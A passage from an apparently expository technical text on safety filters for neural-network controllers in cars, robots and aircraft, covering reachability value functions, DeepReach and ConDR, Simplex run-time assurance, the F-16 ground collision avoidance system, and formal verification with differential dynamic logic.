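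For the braking car, c = d, and the best strategy is to brake fully. The value for a horizon of τ seconds is the distance left after τ seconds of full braking, which is d − vτ + bτ²/2 until the car stops. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car covers 17.5 metres in one second, 30 metres in two and 40 metres in four. A solver that stopped at a two-second horizon would therefore classify a car at 35 metres as safe, even though it hits the wall later. After four seconds, the value settles at

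V = d − v²/(2b).

This is the function h from the stopping-distance argument. It satisfies the equation because its greatest possible rate of change, reached under full braking, is zero, and the other term, c − V, equals the stopping distance, which is never negative.

A disturbance makes the safe set smaller. If a slope can accelerate the car forward by up to 1 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration from braking falls from 5 to 4 m/s². The safe set becomes d ≥ v²/8, and a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres instead of 40.

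### The least restrictive filter

Once V is known, the safety filter only has to compare V(x) with a threshold ε. If V(x) is above ε, the filter passes the network's command unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the command that makes V rise fastest. Researchers call the filter least restrictive when ε = 0, because it then intervenes only on the boundary of the largest safe set. For the car, this is the abrupt version of the barrier filter, which at 20 m/s does nothing until the car reaches the 40-metre mark.

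In practice ε has to be positive. Wabersich and colleagues used 0.02 for the pendulum to cover numerical errors. They also had to apply the safe command for a short time whenever the filter switched, because the motor would otherwise flip rapidly between two torques. They tested the filter with a six-second command that applied full torque in alternating directions to push the pendulum towards its limits. The filter kept the pendulum within its limits and intervened less than a simpler switching filter with a smaller safe set, although the torque still chattered somewhat.

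"Least restrictive" describes where the filter intervenes, and such a filter may not minimise the total intervention over a run. Wabersich and colleagues computed an idealised filter that was given all future commands. It overrode the commands for about the first two seconds, moving the pendulum to a position from which the remaining commands were harmless. Its total correction was far smaller than that of any practical filter they tested.

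### The value function as a barrier function

The value function can also replace the hand-designed h in a barrier filter, which removes most of the chatter. Wherever V has a gradient inside the safe set, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation implies that some admissible command keeps V from falling. That command satisfies the barrier condition for every choice of α, because the condition only requires that V fall no faster than α(V). The resulting filter keeps the largest safe set found by reachability, and its quadratic program intervenes gradually.

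This argument has two gaps. It covers only states inside the safe set, so it does not establish the result about returning from outside. It also fails where V has a kink. For example, a robot heading straight at a round pillar can pass equally well on the left or the right, and the gradient of V jumps there. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a dissertation by Bojan Derajić, therefore treats V as a candidate barrier function rather than a strict one.

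### What a grid costs

A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 cells for a plant with two state variables, such as the car, and 10¹² for a plant with six. At four bytes per cell, the larger grid takes up 4 terabytes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial from this school, calls direct application of the method intractable in most cases because the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six state variables. If the dynamics allow it, a designer can split the plant into smaller systems and solve each one separately.

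Graphics processors have made small problems much faster to solve. Wabersich and colleagues needed about a minute on a laptop to solve the pendulum problem with roughly 20,000 cells. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved Air3D, a standard problem in which one aircraft tries to avoid another that is trying to collide with it. The problem has three state variables, and solving it with about 130,000 cells took 9 milliseconds on one workstation card. On a computer built for robots, they solved a slightly coarser version 66 times per second. At such speeds, a robot could recompute its safe set whenever the wind or the obstacles change.

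With four state variables, the solver took 16 milliseconds on a grid with 31 points per dimension and 220 milliseconds with 51. A six-dimensional grid with 51 points per dimension would have 2,601 times as many cells. Even if each cell took no longer, the computation would take almost ten minutes, and a single copy of V would need about 70 gigabytes, while the card has 20. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the exponential growth with dimension remains.

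Weekly and Bayen's tests also show how much a grid solution depends on numerical choices. For Air3D, their unsafe region differed from that of an established solver by four cells out of about 11,200. For the four-dimensional problem, the two regions at first differed in size by more than 7 per cent. Weekly and Bayen traced this gap to differences in how the programs treat the edge of the grid and how much they smooth the solution. After they matched both settings, the gap fell below 1 per cent. A designer who relies on a computed safe set needs a buffer larger than such errors.

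### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) stores the value function in a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a horizon τ and returns a value. Training samples random states and horizons, differentiates the network's output and inserts the derivatives into the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the residual, which is the amount by which the equation fails to hold. This requires no solved examples. Training starts near τ = 0, where V is c, and gradually lengthens the horizon.

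The networks in the experiments below have fewer than a million weights, even for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁶ points for the same quadrotor.

Later versions address particular weaknesses. One constrains the form of the output so that V equals c exactly at τ = 0. Others guide the training with solutions of simpler equations or with trajectories from model predictive control, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), which is mainly about plants whose state the controller can only estimate. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) covers plants for which a program has to search for the best command and the worst disturbance because no formula gives them. However, according to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach uses data inefficiently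 and has particular trouble with high-dimensional plants that have complex dynamics and constraints.

A network also lacks the guarantee that the exact solution provides. Its residual is never zero everywhere, and DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally. The filter intervenes unnecessarily where V is too low, and may treat a state as safe when failure is already unavoidable where V is too high. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared DeepReach with the true solution on two problems that can be solved on a grid. The learned value was at or below the true value, which is the safe side, at only 66 per cent of states in Air3D and 47 per cent in a version of the same problem with six state variables.

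### How much of the guarantee sampling recovers

If the residual were never more than δ on the unsafe side, and V never exceeded c, V would be too high by at most δT over a horizon of T seconds. For the car, a bound of 0.5 metres per second over four seconds gives an error of at most 2 metres, so a filter that acted at V ≤ 2 metres instead of V ≤ 0 would be safe again. But the bound has to hold at every state and horizon, and nobody can check them all.

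Givens and colleagues estimate δ by computing the violation at 200,000 random pairs of state and horizon, sorting the results and taking the one at rank 198,137, slightly above the 99th percentile. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the violation is at most this value on at least 99 per cent of the distribution they sampled from. Lin and Bansal had applied the same kind of statistical bound to simulated runs in 2024.

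The remaining 1 per cent can contain violations of any size. A plant also does not visit states at random, and its controller may often steer it into that 1 per cent. The bound therefore measures how good the network is but does not prove that the shifted set is safe.

Givens and colleagues' method, Conservative DeepReach (ConDR), changes the training so that errors tend to fall on the safe side. The form of the network ensures that V never exceeds c. The training penalises errors on the unsafe side much more heavily than those on the safe side, and it aims for a residual slightly below zero to leave room for mistakes. They prove that an exact solution of this modified equation would never classify an unsafe state as safe, but a trained network only approximates it. ConDR's value was on the safe side of the true solution at 96 per cent of states in Air3D and 99 per cent in the six-variable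 version.

They then used the learned values in least restrictive filters. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision, with 400 starting states for each trained network.

| Plant | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
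| Three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because nobody had verified that the starting states were safe. A second test ruled this out by starting only from states that the grid solution had confirmed as safe. In Air3D, ConDR had no collisions against an aircraft that simply chased the other one. In the six-variable version, against an opponent trained to cause collisions, ConDR still had collisions in 7.8 per cent of runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for DeepReach and 16 per cent without a filter. The exact value function would prevent all collisions from these states within its horizon.

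Treating more states as unsafe does not always make a filter safer. When Givens and colleagues trained a version with only the penalty for errors on the unsafe side, the network converged to a value that classified every state as unsafe. The filter then overrode the controller all the time, and 34.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision, about twice as many as with no filter. The filter computes the safe command from the gradient of V, which is not useful when V is wrong in this way.

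### Learned reachability for mobile robots

Each value function applies to only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse needs a new one. Derajić computes value functions for many arrangements on a grid in advance and trains a network on the results. This network takes the current obstacle map as input and outputs the weights of a second, much smaller network, which returns V for any state. The large network runs only when the map changes, while the controller can query the small network hundreds of times per second. The learned barrier that completed all ten hardware layouts in the ORN-CBF tests works this way.

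The small network learns the difference r = c − V, which is never negative, and the program computes V by subtracting r from the distance c that the sensors supply. For the car, r is the stopping distance. Errors in the network can never make a state inside a mapped obstacle count as safe, but the network can still underestimate r. If it predicts a stopping distance of 35 metres at 20 m/s when the true distance is 40, a car 37 metres from an obstacle counts as safe although it can no longer stop in time.

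For moving obstacles, Derajić computes V for the robot and one obstacle in relative coordinates, which keeps the collision region fixed. At run time, he combines one such function per obstacle. Another of his methods produces training data with a tree search instead of a grid. If the input enters the dynamics linearly and its limits form a polygon or a similar shape with corners, the best command always lies at a corner, so the search needs to consider only the corners. For a car with an accelerator and brakes, these are full throttle and full braking. The search supplied training values for plants with up to 13 state variables, more than his grid solver could handle.

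All of these methods for unfamiliar surroundings depend on seeing obstacles early enough. A car at 20 m/s that can see only 30 metres ahead may detect a wall too late to avoid it, and no value function computed from its map will show the danger in advance. A new observation can also suddenly shrink the safe set and leave the robot outside it. Derajić therefore requires unseen obstacles to be far enough away that the robot can avoid them once they appear, which limits the robot's speed to what its sensors and brakes allow.

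## Keeping a trusted fallback manoeuvre in reach

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set over every state a plant could be in. Run-time assurance avoids that computation by checking only the states the plant is about to reach. Designers choose a trusted manoeuvre, such as a full stop, and the system passes a command only if the manoeuvre would still work afterwards.

The idea began as a way to upgrade software safely. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues described in 1998. In a Simplex system, an experimental controller runs the plant, and a reliable one takes over if the experimental one fails.

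Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) at the US Air Force Research Laboratory argue for using the same arrangement with neural networks in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. As with a barrier filter, engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof, and the safety check does not get harder to verify as the network grows. The alternative is to gain confidence in the network itself. In commercial aviation, a dangerous failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

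### The Simplex loop

A Simplex system that looks ahead by simulation repeats four steps in every control cycle:

1. The learned controller reads the state and proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the plant model to predict the state one cycle later if the plant receives this command.
3. From the predicted state, the monitor simulates the fallback controller up to a fixed horizon. By then the plant has to be in a terminal set, where the fallback can keep it for ever. For the braking car, this means standing still short of the wall.
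4. If every simulated state satisfies the constraint and the last one lies in the terminal set, the switch passes the network's command. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², the braking car needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose there are ten cycles per second and the network always holds the car's speed. When the car is 43 metres from the wall, the monitor predicts that it will be 41 metres away one cycle later, so the network's command passes. In the next cycle the prediction is 39 metres, so the switch applies the brakes while the car is still 41 metres away.

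The safety argument is an induction over the cycles. Suppose the fallback works from the present state. If the network's command passes the monitor's check, the fallback also works from the next state, because this is what the monitor checks. If the command fails, the plant starts on the fallback trajectory, which was already known to be safe. The induction also requires a first state from which the fallback works, so engineers must switch the system on only in such a state.

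The switch also needs a rule for giving control back to the network. An unlatched switch gives it back as soon as the check succeeds again. In the example, it releases the brakes for one cycle when the car has slowed to 10 m/s, because coasting for a tenth of a second at that speed uses up exactly the 1 metre of margin left. It then brakes again, and the car stops right at the wall. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a complete stop, so the car stops 1 metre short of the wall. Hobbs and colleagues note that repeated switching can also wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

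### What needs a proof

Engineers do not have to prove anything about the network's weights, its training or the quality of its commands. The monitor needs only the proposed command, which a simple limiter can keep within the actuators' range. The network can even be discontinuous, a case that the theorems for barrier filters do not cover.

The other components have to be verified instead. The plant model has to predict the fallback manoeuvre accurately enough, and the terminal set has to be forward invariant under the fallback. The monitor and the switch have to work correctly and finish within each cycle. The monitor simulates only a finite number of points, so a trajectory could leave the constraint set between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider this approximation good enough for most practical purposes and suggest smaller time steps or a safety margin where it is not.

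Some researchers verify the fallback controller thoroughly in advance, together with the monitor and the switch. Others use the fallback to propose trajectories. The monitor checks each proposed trajectory and stores the latest one that passed. If the fallback later fails to find a new one, the plant follows the stored trajectory to the terminal set. With this approach, even an unverified neural network can serve as the fallback.

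A monitor can also look up the safe set in a stored formula or table instead of simulating. This takes less computation at run time, but engineers have to find the set first, and for complicated plants the sets they find are often much too small. With simulation, they only have to update a few parameters when the surroundings change, but longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

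### The safe set that a manoeuvre defines

Let c(x) be the margin by which a state satisfies the constraint, and let φ_t(x) be the state after following the fallback from x for t seconds. The smallest margin along the way is

h(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of c(φ_t(x)).

If h(x) ≥ 0, the fallback never violates the constraint when started from x. For the same reason as with the reachability value, h never decreases while the fallback is in control, so the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant under the fallback.

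For the car under full braking, the smallest margin is the distance left when it stops:

h = d − v²/(2b).

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability produces the same function, but it requires a calculation over all states instead of one simulated stop. The two methods agree here because full braking is the best the car can do. In general, h(x) can never exceed the reachability value V(x), because V uses the best possible commands and h uses one fixed manoeuvre. If the fallback brakes at half strength, for example, the safe set shrinks to d ≥ v²/b.

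If one fallback leaves at least as much margin as another from every state, its safe set is at least as large. Suppose the obstacle is a parked car instead of a wall, and the lane beside it is free. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. Moving 2 metres sideways and straightening out takes about 1.3 seconds with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², and the car covers about 25 metres in that time. A fallback that can choose between braking and swerving is therefore safe from many states where braking alone is not. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting each other, considers nine manoeuvres.

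A computer cannot simulate an endless trajectory, so in practice h has a finite horizon T and a terminal set. If the terminal set consists of the states with s(x) ≥ 0, then

h(x) = min{ s(φ_T(x)), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of c(φ_t(x)) }.

When the horizon T is zero, the safe set is the terminal set, and a longer horizon enlarges the safe set. The terminal set can be small, so engineers can often find one from everyday knowledge of the plant. For example, a ground vehicle can stand still, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air. But such a set may have no interior, in which case the slightest disturbance pushes the plant out. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using either a fallback that returns the plant to the set or a somewhat larger set around the original.

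*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) shows how much the choice of fallback and horizon affects performance. Its fallback uses the least control effort to bring a linear plant exactly to a resting point after T seconds, so the terminal set is a single point. In simulation, a simplified F-16 had to pitch up from 2 to 9 degrees within its limits. The aircraft settled more slowly than with a conventional fallback when the horizon was 0.05 seconds, and faster when it was above 0.2 seconds, though lengthening it further brought little improvement. All the filters kept the aircraft within its limits.

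### When the smallest margin is a barrier function

An engineer who has a fallback and a simulator can use h in a barrier filter without designing a formula by hand. The simulation includes the actuator limits, which hand-designed functions often leave out. Freire and Nicotra (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy*, prove that h is a control barrier function if it is continuously differentiable and the constraint sets are closed and bounded. Their fallback steers the plant to a resting point that the filter can move and that counts as part of the state.

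The weak point is that h, like the reachability value, can have kinks where it is not differentiable, for example where the closest approach shifts from one obstacle to another. Freire and Nicotra handle such points with generalised gradients. Other designers avoid taking the minimum by imposing one inequality for each moment of the simulated trajectory.

To see how this works, let u_b(x) be the fallback's command, and let S(t) be the matrix that describes how a small change in the present state shifts the predicted state t seconds ahead. The filter requires

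∇c(φ_t(x)) · S(t) g(x)(u − u_b(x)) ≥ −α(c(φ_t(x))) for all t from 0 to T,

with a similar inequality for the terminal set. The left side is the rate at which the margin at one fixed future moment changes because the plant receives u instead of u_b. If u equals u_b, the left side is zero, so inside the safe set the fallback's own command always satisfies these inequalities. For the braking car, the strictest one belongs to the moment when the car stops, and it gives u ≤ b(αh/v − 1), the same limit as the hand-designed barrier.

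All of these inequalities are linear in u, so the filter can still solve a quadratic program. The computer finds the matrix S by solving a second set of differential equations along with the trajectory. A quadrotor with 13 state variables needs 169 of these equations, a tiny number compared with the points in a reachability grid.

### Four ways to use a fallback

Osbert Bastani developed model predictive shielding, which is essentially the Simplex loop described above. Devansh Agrawal, Ruichang Chen and Dimitra Panagou developed gatekeeper, which also tests later times for switching to the fallback. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter searches for a new fallback manoeuvre in every cycle instead of using a fixed one.

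| Filter | What it simulates | When it intervenes | Terminal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | The fallback from the present state | When a command would shrink a margin along the fallback too fast; it then sends the nearest allowed command | Invariant under the fallback |
| Model predictive shielding | One cycle of the network, then the fallback | When this trajectory fails; the fallback takes over | Invariant under the fallback |
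| gatekeeper | The network for various lengths of time, then the fallback | When no length of time works; the fallback takes over | Invariant under the fallback |
| Predictive safety filter | A sequence of commands that an optimiser chooses | When no safe sequence starts with the network's command; it sends the nearest first command that works | Invariant under some known controller |

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare model predictive shielding, gatekeeper and the backup barrier filter in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. They prove that gatekeeper accepts the network's command in every state where model predictive shielding does, because both apply the same test and gatekeeper tries more switching times. Gatekeeper also accepts the command wherever the backup barrier filter would leave it unchanged, except possibly at the edge of that region.

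The additional switching times matter when the fallback is riskier than carrying on. In one simulation, a car drives in a clear lane, and its fallback is to move across an occupied lane into an empty one. The backup barrier filter and model predictive shielding both made the car change lanes unnecessarily. Gatekeeper never intervened, because it computed that the car could stay in its lane for several seconds and still change lanes later.

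In their other driving task, a robot had to travel along a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed, and the robot could avoid it only by entering a pocket in the side wall. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal, following its nominal controller 87.5 per cent of the time. With model predictive shielding and the backup barrier filter, the robot kept retreating into the pocket and never reached the goal. It followed the nominal controller 55.3 per cent of the time with shielding and 28.8 per cent with the filter.

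These averages come from five simulated runs per task, all with conventional nominal controllers, and Panagou co-authored both the comparison and gatekeeper. The method also needs a forecast of the network's commands over several seconds. For a network that steers by camera, this would require simulating the images the camera will capture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding when the search horizon is short or there are few switching times.

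### Searching for an escape route

In each cycle, the predictive safety filter chooses a sequence of N commands u₀, …, u_{N−1} by solving

minimise ‖u₀ − k(x)‖²

subject to the plant model, the constraints at every step and a final state in the terminal set. Here k(x) is the network's command. The filter sends u₀ to the plant and solves the problem again in the next cycle. If the network's command is the start of some safe sequence, u₀ equals it and the filter changes nothing.

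Once the problem has a solution, it stays solvable, because in the next cycle the optimiser can drop the command it has already sent, keep the rest of the sequence and add one command from the controller that holds the plant in the terminal set. The plant therefore always has a complete fallback manoeuvre, and the optimiser can improve on it whenever the situation allows. However, the optimisation problem is usually nonlinear and involves choosing N times as many commands as a barrier filter's does.

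A plant can satisfy its constraints without ever settling down. A car, for example, could weave within its lane forever. To prevent this, *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on a cost function that measures the distance from the desired motion. The limit falls each cycle, so the plant has to converge whatever the network commands.

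Tearle and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter on a 1:28 scale remote-controlled racing car, on a track 80 centimetres wide. Their model of the car had six state variables and included the nonlinear forces of sliding tyres. The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Its terminal set contained states close to driving along the centre line at constant speed.

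In the first test, a person drove the car with a joystick. While they drove sensibly, the filter left their commands almost unchanged. When they then deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall, the filter corrected both steering and throttle and kept the car on the track.

In the second test, a small neural network learned to imitate an expert controller while it drove the real car with the filter active. At first its steering would have cut corners, and the filter often had to correct it. By the fifth round of training, the network followed the expert's line more closely and needed almost no major corrections.

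The experiment shows that the method can keep up with a fast, nonlinear vehicle, but its guarantee is incomplete. Tearle and colleagues let the optimiser violate the track limits and the terminal condition at a penalty, so that it always returned an answer. They designed the terminal set for bends of constant curvature, and it is not strictly invariant where one bend meets the next. They checked the set by searching for counterexamples from 1,000 random starting points and found none, but this does not prove that none exist.

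### The F-16's ground collision system

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting over the radio for him to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun fitting in the autumn of 2014, took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

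Auto GCAS is a Simplex system with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It has one fallback manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow during this manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. If the path meets the terrain, the system starts the manoeuvre and holds it until the aircraft is on a clear course.

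The height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive can be calculated much like a stopping distance. At 400 knots (206 m/s), a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to curve the flight path upwards, with a radius of about 1.1 kilometres. In a 45-degree dive, an aircraft that has already levelled its wings therefore loses roughly 300 metres before it stops descending.

The designers also had to decide how late the system should act. They measured the time available, meaning the time left until even an immediate manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds available would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the 45-degree dive, 1.5 seconds correspond to about 220 metres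 of height.

Preventing collisions came third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system must also check its own inputs, because a navigation fault could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

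Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98 per cent. That makes it a valuable backup for pilots who rarely steer towards the ground, but it would not make a poor controller safe. Suppose that a network steered towards the ground once in 1,000 flight hours and the system prevented 98 per cent of the crashes. The aircraft would still crash once in 50,000 hours, far more often than once in a billion. Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller.

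The system remains in use. The official photo caption *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) describes maintenance on it at Holloman Air Force Base in March 2026, but gives no number of saves.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The US Air Force has also let learned controllers fly a modified F-16, the X-62A. According to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*, algorithms began flying the aircraft in tests of close-range combat manoeuvres against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023. In April 2026, an AI agent used data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin, which supplied the sensor, reports 27 interceptions in eight flights.

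El Cronista mentions controlled conditions and safety systems but does not describe them. The number of interceptions measures how well the agent did its task, but to judge the safeguards we would need to know how often a monitor or a person on board overrode the agent, and whether the aircraft could still have recovered each time. The same information will matter for a second group of modified F-16s that AI agents can fly. Stassis (2026) reported in July, in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, that piloted flights and autonomy tests on these aircraft had recently begun.

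## Deriving a rule from the physics and proving that the network obeys it

Barrier filters and Simplex systems correct an unproved network's commands while the plant is running. André Platzer, Stefan Mitsch, Samuel Teuber and their colleagues aim to prove the network safe before the plant starts. They use the equations of motion to derive a control envelope, a rule that gives every safe command for each state, and prove that the rule is safe. They then prove that a particular network never issues a command outside the envelope, so it needs no override at run time.

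Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that other ways of verifying a network leave too much out. Some tools check only the network's inputs and outputs and ignore the plant. Others analyse the network and plant together, but only over a limited time, often seconds, whereas a cruise control must be safe for a trip of any length. An envelope covers unlimited time. Engineers must check the network again after retraining, which a filter would not require, but they can reuse the envelope and its proof without analysing the physics again.

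### One program for the controller and the plant

Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is used to prove such claims. Its programs can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions, so one program can describe both the control software and the moving plant.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true |
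| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α∗ | Repeat α any number of times |

The formula [α]ψ states that ψ is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ states that it is true after at least one. A typical safety claim has the form

initial condition → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe.

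In each round of this loop, the controller picks a command and the plant then moves. The claim is that the plant is safe after any number of rounds, from any permitted starting state. The plant program may stop at any moment within a round, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

For the braking car, the controller program offers two options:

u := −b ∪ (u := ∗; ?(−b ≤ u ≤ A and R)).

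The car may always brake fully. It may also use any other command between full braking and the greatest acceleration A, provided that the command satisfies a rule R, which we still have to find. The program leaves open which permitted command the controller prefers, so a network can learn to choose among them for comfort or fuel economy. The plant program starts a clock and lets the car move for at most T seconds:

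t := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0).

The loop can repeat indefinitely, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, implies safety and stays true after each round. For the car, d ≥ v²/(2b) is such an invariant if R is correct. Researchers carry out these proofs in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL.

### The braking rule at ten decisions per second

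Because the car can overshoot the edge of the safe set between two decisions, the rule R has to look one period ahead. Under a constant command u, the car covers vT + uT²/2 metres in T seconds and ends up at the speed v + uT. It must then still have room to stop:

d ≥ vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2b).

The table applies the rule to a car at 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds.

| Command | Distance covered in one period | Stopping distance afterwards | Allowed from |
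|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 1.98 metres | 38.03 metres | 40 metres |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.99 metres | 39.01 metres | 41 metres |
| Coast | 2 metres | 40 metres | 42 metres |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 metres | 40.80 metres | About 42.8 metres |

Checking the margin d − v²/(2b) at the end of the period is enough. No command brakes harder than b, so the margin never rises, and if it is non-negative at the end, it was non-negative throughout. The distance needed for coasting depends heavily on the length of the period. A controller that decided just twice per second could coast only from 50 metres or more away.

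The formula needs a separate case when the car stops before the period is over, because it would otherwise use a negative final speed for a car that is standing still. The rule is then that the car must stop short of the wall, d ≥ v²/(2|u|). Teuber and colleagues' main example is a car with cruise control that follows another car at constant speed. They use essentially the same rule, with the gap and the relative speed in place of d and v, and they also need the extra case.

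### Turning the envelope into a test

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method converts a proved envelope into a formula that relates the old state to the controller's new command. The formula is correct if, whenever it is true, some run of the envelope's controller program would have produced the same command. For the car, with u⁺ as the new command, the formula is

u⁺ = −b, or −b ≤ u⁺ ≤ A and d ≥ vT + u⁺T²/2 + (v + u⁺T)²/(2b),

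plus the case for stopping within the period.

Engineers can run this formula as a monitor next to the network, creating a Simplex system whose monitor evaluates a formula instead of simulating a full stop. Justified speculative control, which Nathan Fulton and Platzer published in 2018, works this way. It treats the learned controller as a black box and enforces the proved rule at run time.

Teuber and colleagues use the formula before deployment instead. The network π has to satisfy an implication at every state it could meet. With the car's numbers, it reads:

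if v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/10, then u = π(d, v) is either −5 or lies between −5 and A with d ≥ 0.1v + 0.005u + (v + 0.1u)²/10.

A network that coasts at 20 m/s and 41 metres violates this, because the right side of the inequality is 42. The implication concerns a single decision and does not refer to a trajectory. The proof of the envelope already covers the motion that follows the decision.

The implication is hardest to satisfy at the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is enough. A network's output changes gradually with its inputs, so it would have to command full braking slightly early, or command more than the brakes can deliver, with a limiter capping the command. A designer can make this easier by choosing a smaller safe set. For the half-strength set d ≥ v²/5, for example, any braking between 2.5 and 5 m/s² is acceptable at the edge.

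### The theorem

Teuber and colleagues call their method VerSAILLE, for "Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes". Its main theorem starts from an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, with a loop invariant and a ModelPlex formula. Suppose that a sound verifier, meaning one that never misses a violation, finds no input that satisfies the invariant and for which the network's command violates the formula. Then the safety claim remains true when the network replaces the envelope's controller:

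initial condition → [(network; plant)∗] safe.

To state this in dL, Teuber and colleagues must represent the network as a program, which they call its nondeterministic mirror. The program sets the outputs to arbitrary values and continues only if the network computes those values. The proof is by induction over the rounds of the loop. If the state satisfies the invariant, the network's command satisfies the formula, so the envelope's controller could have issued the same command. The envelope's proof therefore covers the plant's motion in that round, and the invariant holds again at the end.

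The theorem applies to feed-forward networks with almost any common activation function, including sigmoid and tanh. Engineers can also restrict the claim to the range of values they trained the network on. This is often necessary because a network can produce any output on inputs far outside its training data. But the guarantee then doesn't cover a car that leaves this range, for example by falling further behind than any car did in training.

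### Checking a curved rule with straight-line tools

Existing network verification tools cannot check the car's implication directly, because they accept only linear constraints and v² is not linear. They also require a query in a fixed form, with one set of input conditions and a list of forbidden output regions, while the formulas from ModelPlex combine "and" and "or" in any order. Teuber and colleagues wrote a second algorithm, Mosaic, to translate these formulas into queries the tools can check.

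Mosaic first adds linear approximations of the curved constraints. For the car at speeds up to 20 m/s, we could approximate d ≥ v²/10 by saying that 10 metres is always enough at up to 10 m/s and 40 metres is always enough above that. A finer approximation would use more pieces. Mosaic also keeps the exact constraint in the query, so the query's meaning does not change.

Mosaic then cuts the input space into non-overlapping tiles and writes one linear query for each tile, listing all the forbidden outputs there. The usual method of splitting a formula would make the verifier analyse the same inputs again for every forbidden output region. For one of the aircraft networks described below, that method could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

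The verifier may report a violation that exists only because of the approximation. To check for this, Mosaic uses a property of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two modes, the whole network is linear, so Mosaic can replace it with a single linear formula in the region containing each reported violation. A general-purpose solver then checks the exact, curved constraint in that region. This problem is small because its only unknowns are the network's inputs, and the car's network has two.

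Mosaic reports that a network is safe only if no violation exists, and any violation it reports is real. It can also list every region that contains a violation. Its worst-case running time doubles with each additional ReLU, although in practice it usually runs much faster.

### A cruise control and an airship

For the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two networks that issued a command every 0.1 seconds. The larger one, with four layers of 64 ReLUs, was unsafe. It gave wrong commands for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and one of these led to a crash in simulation.

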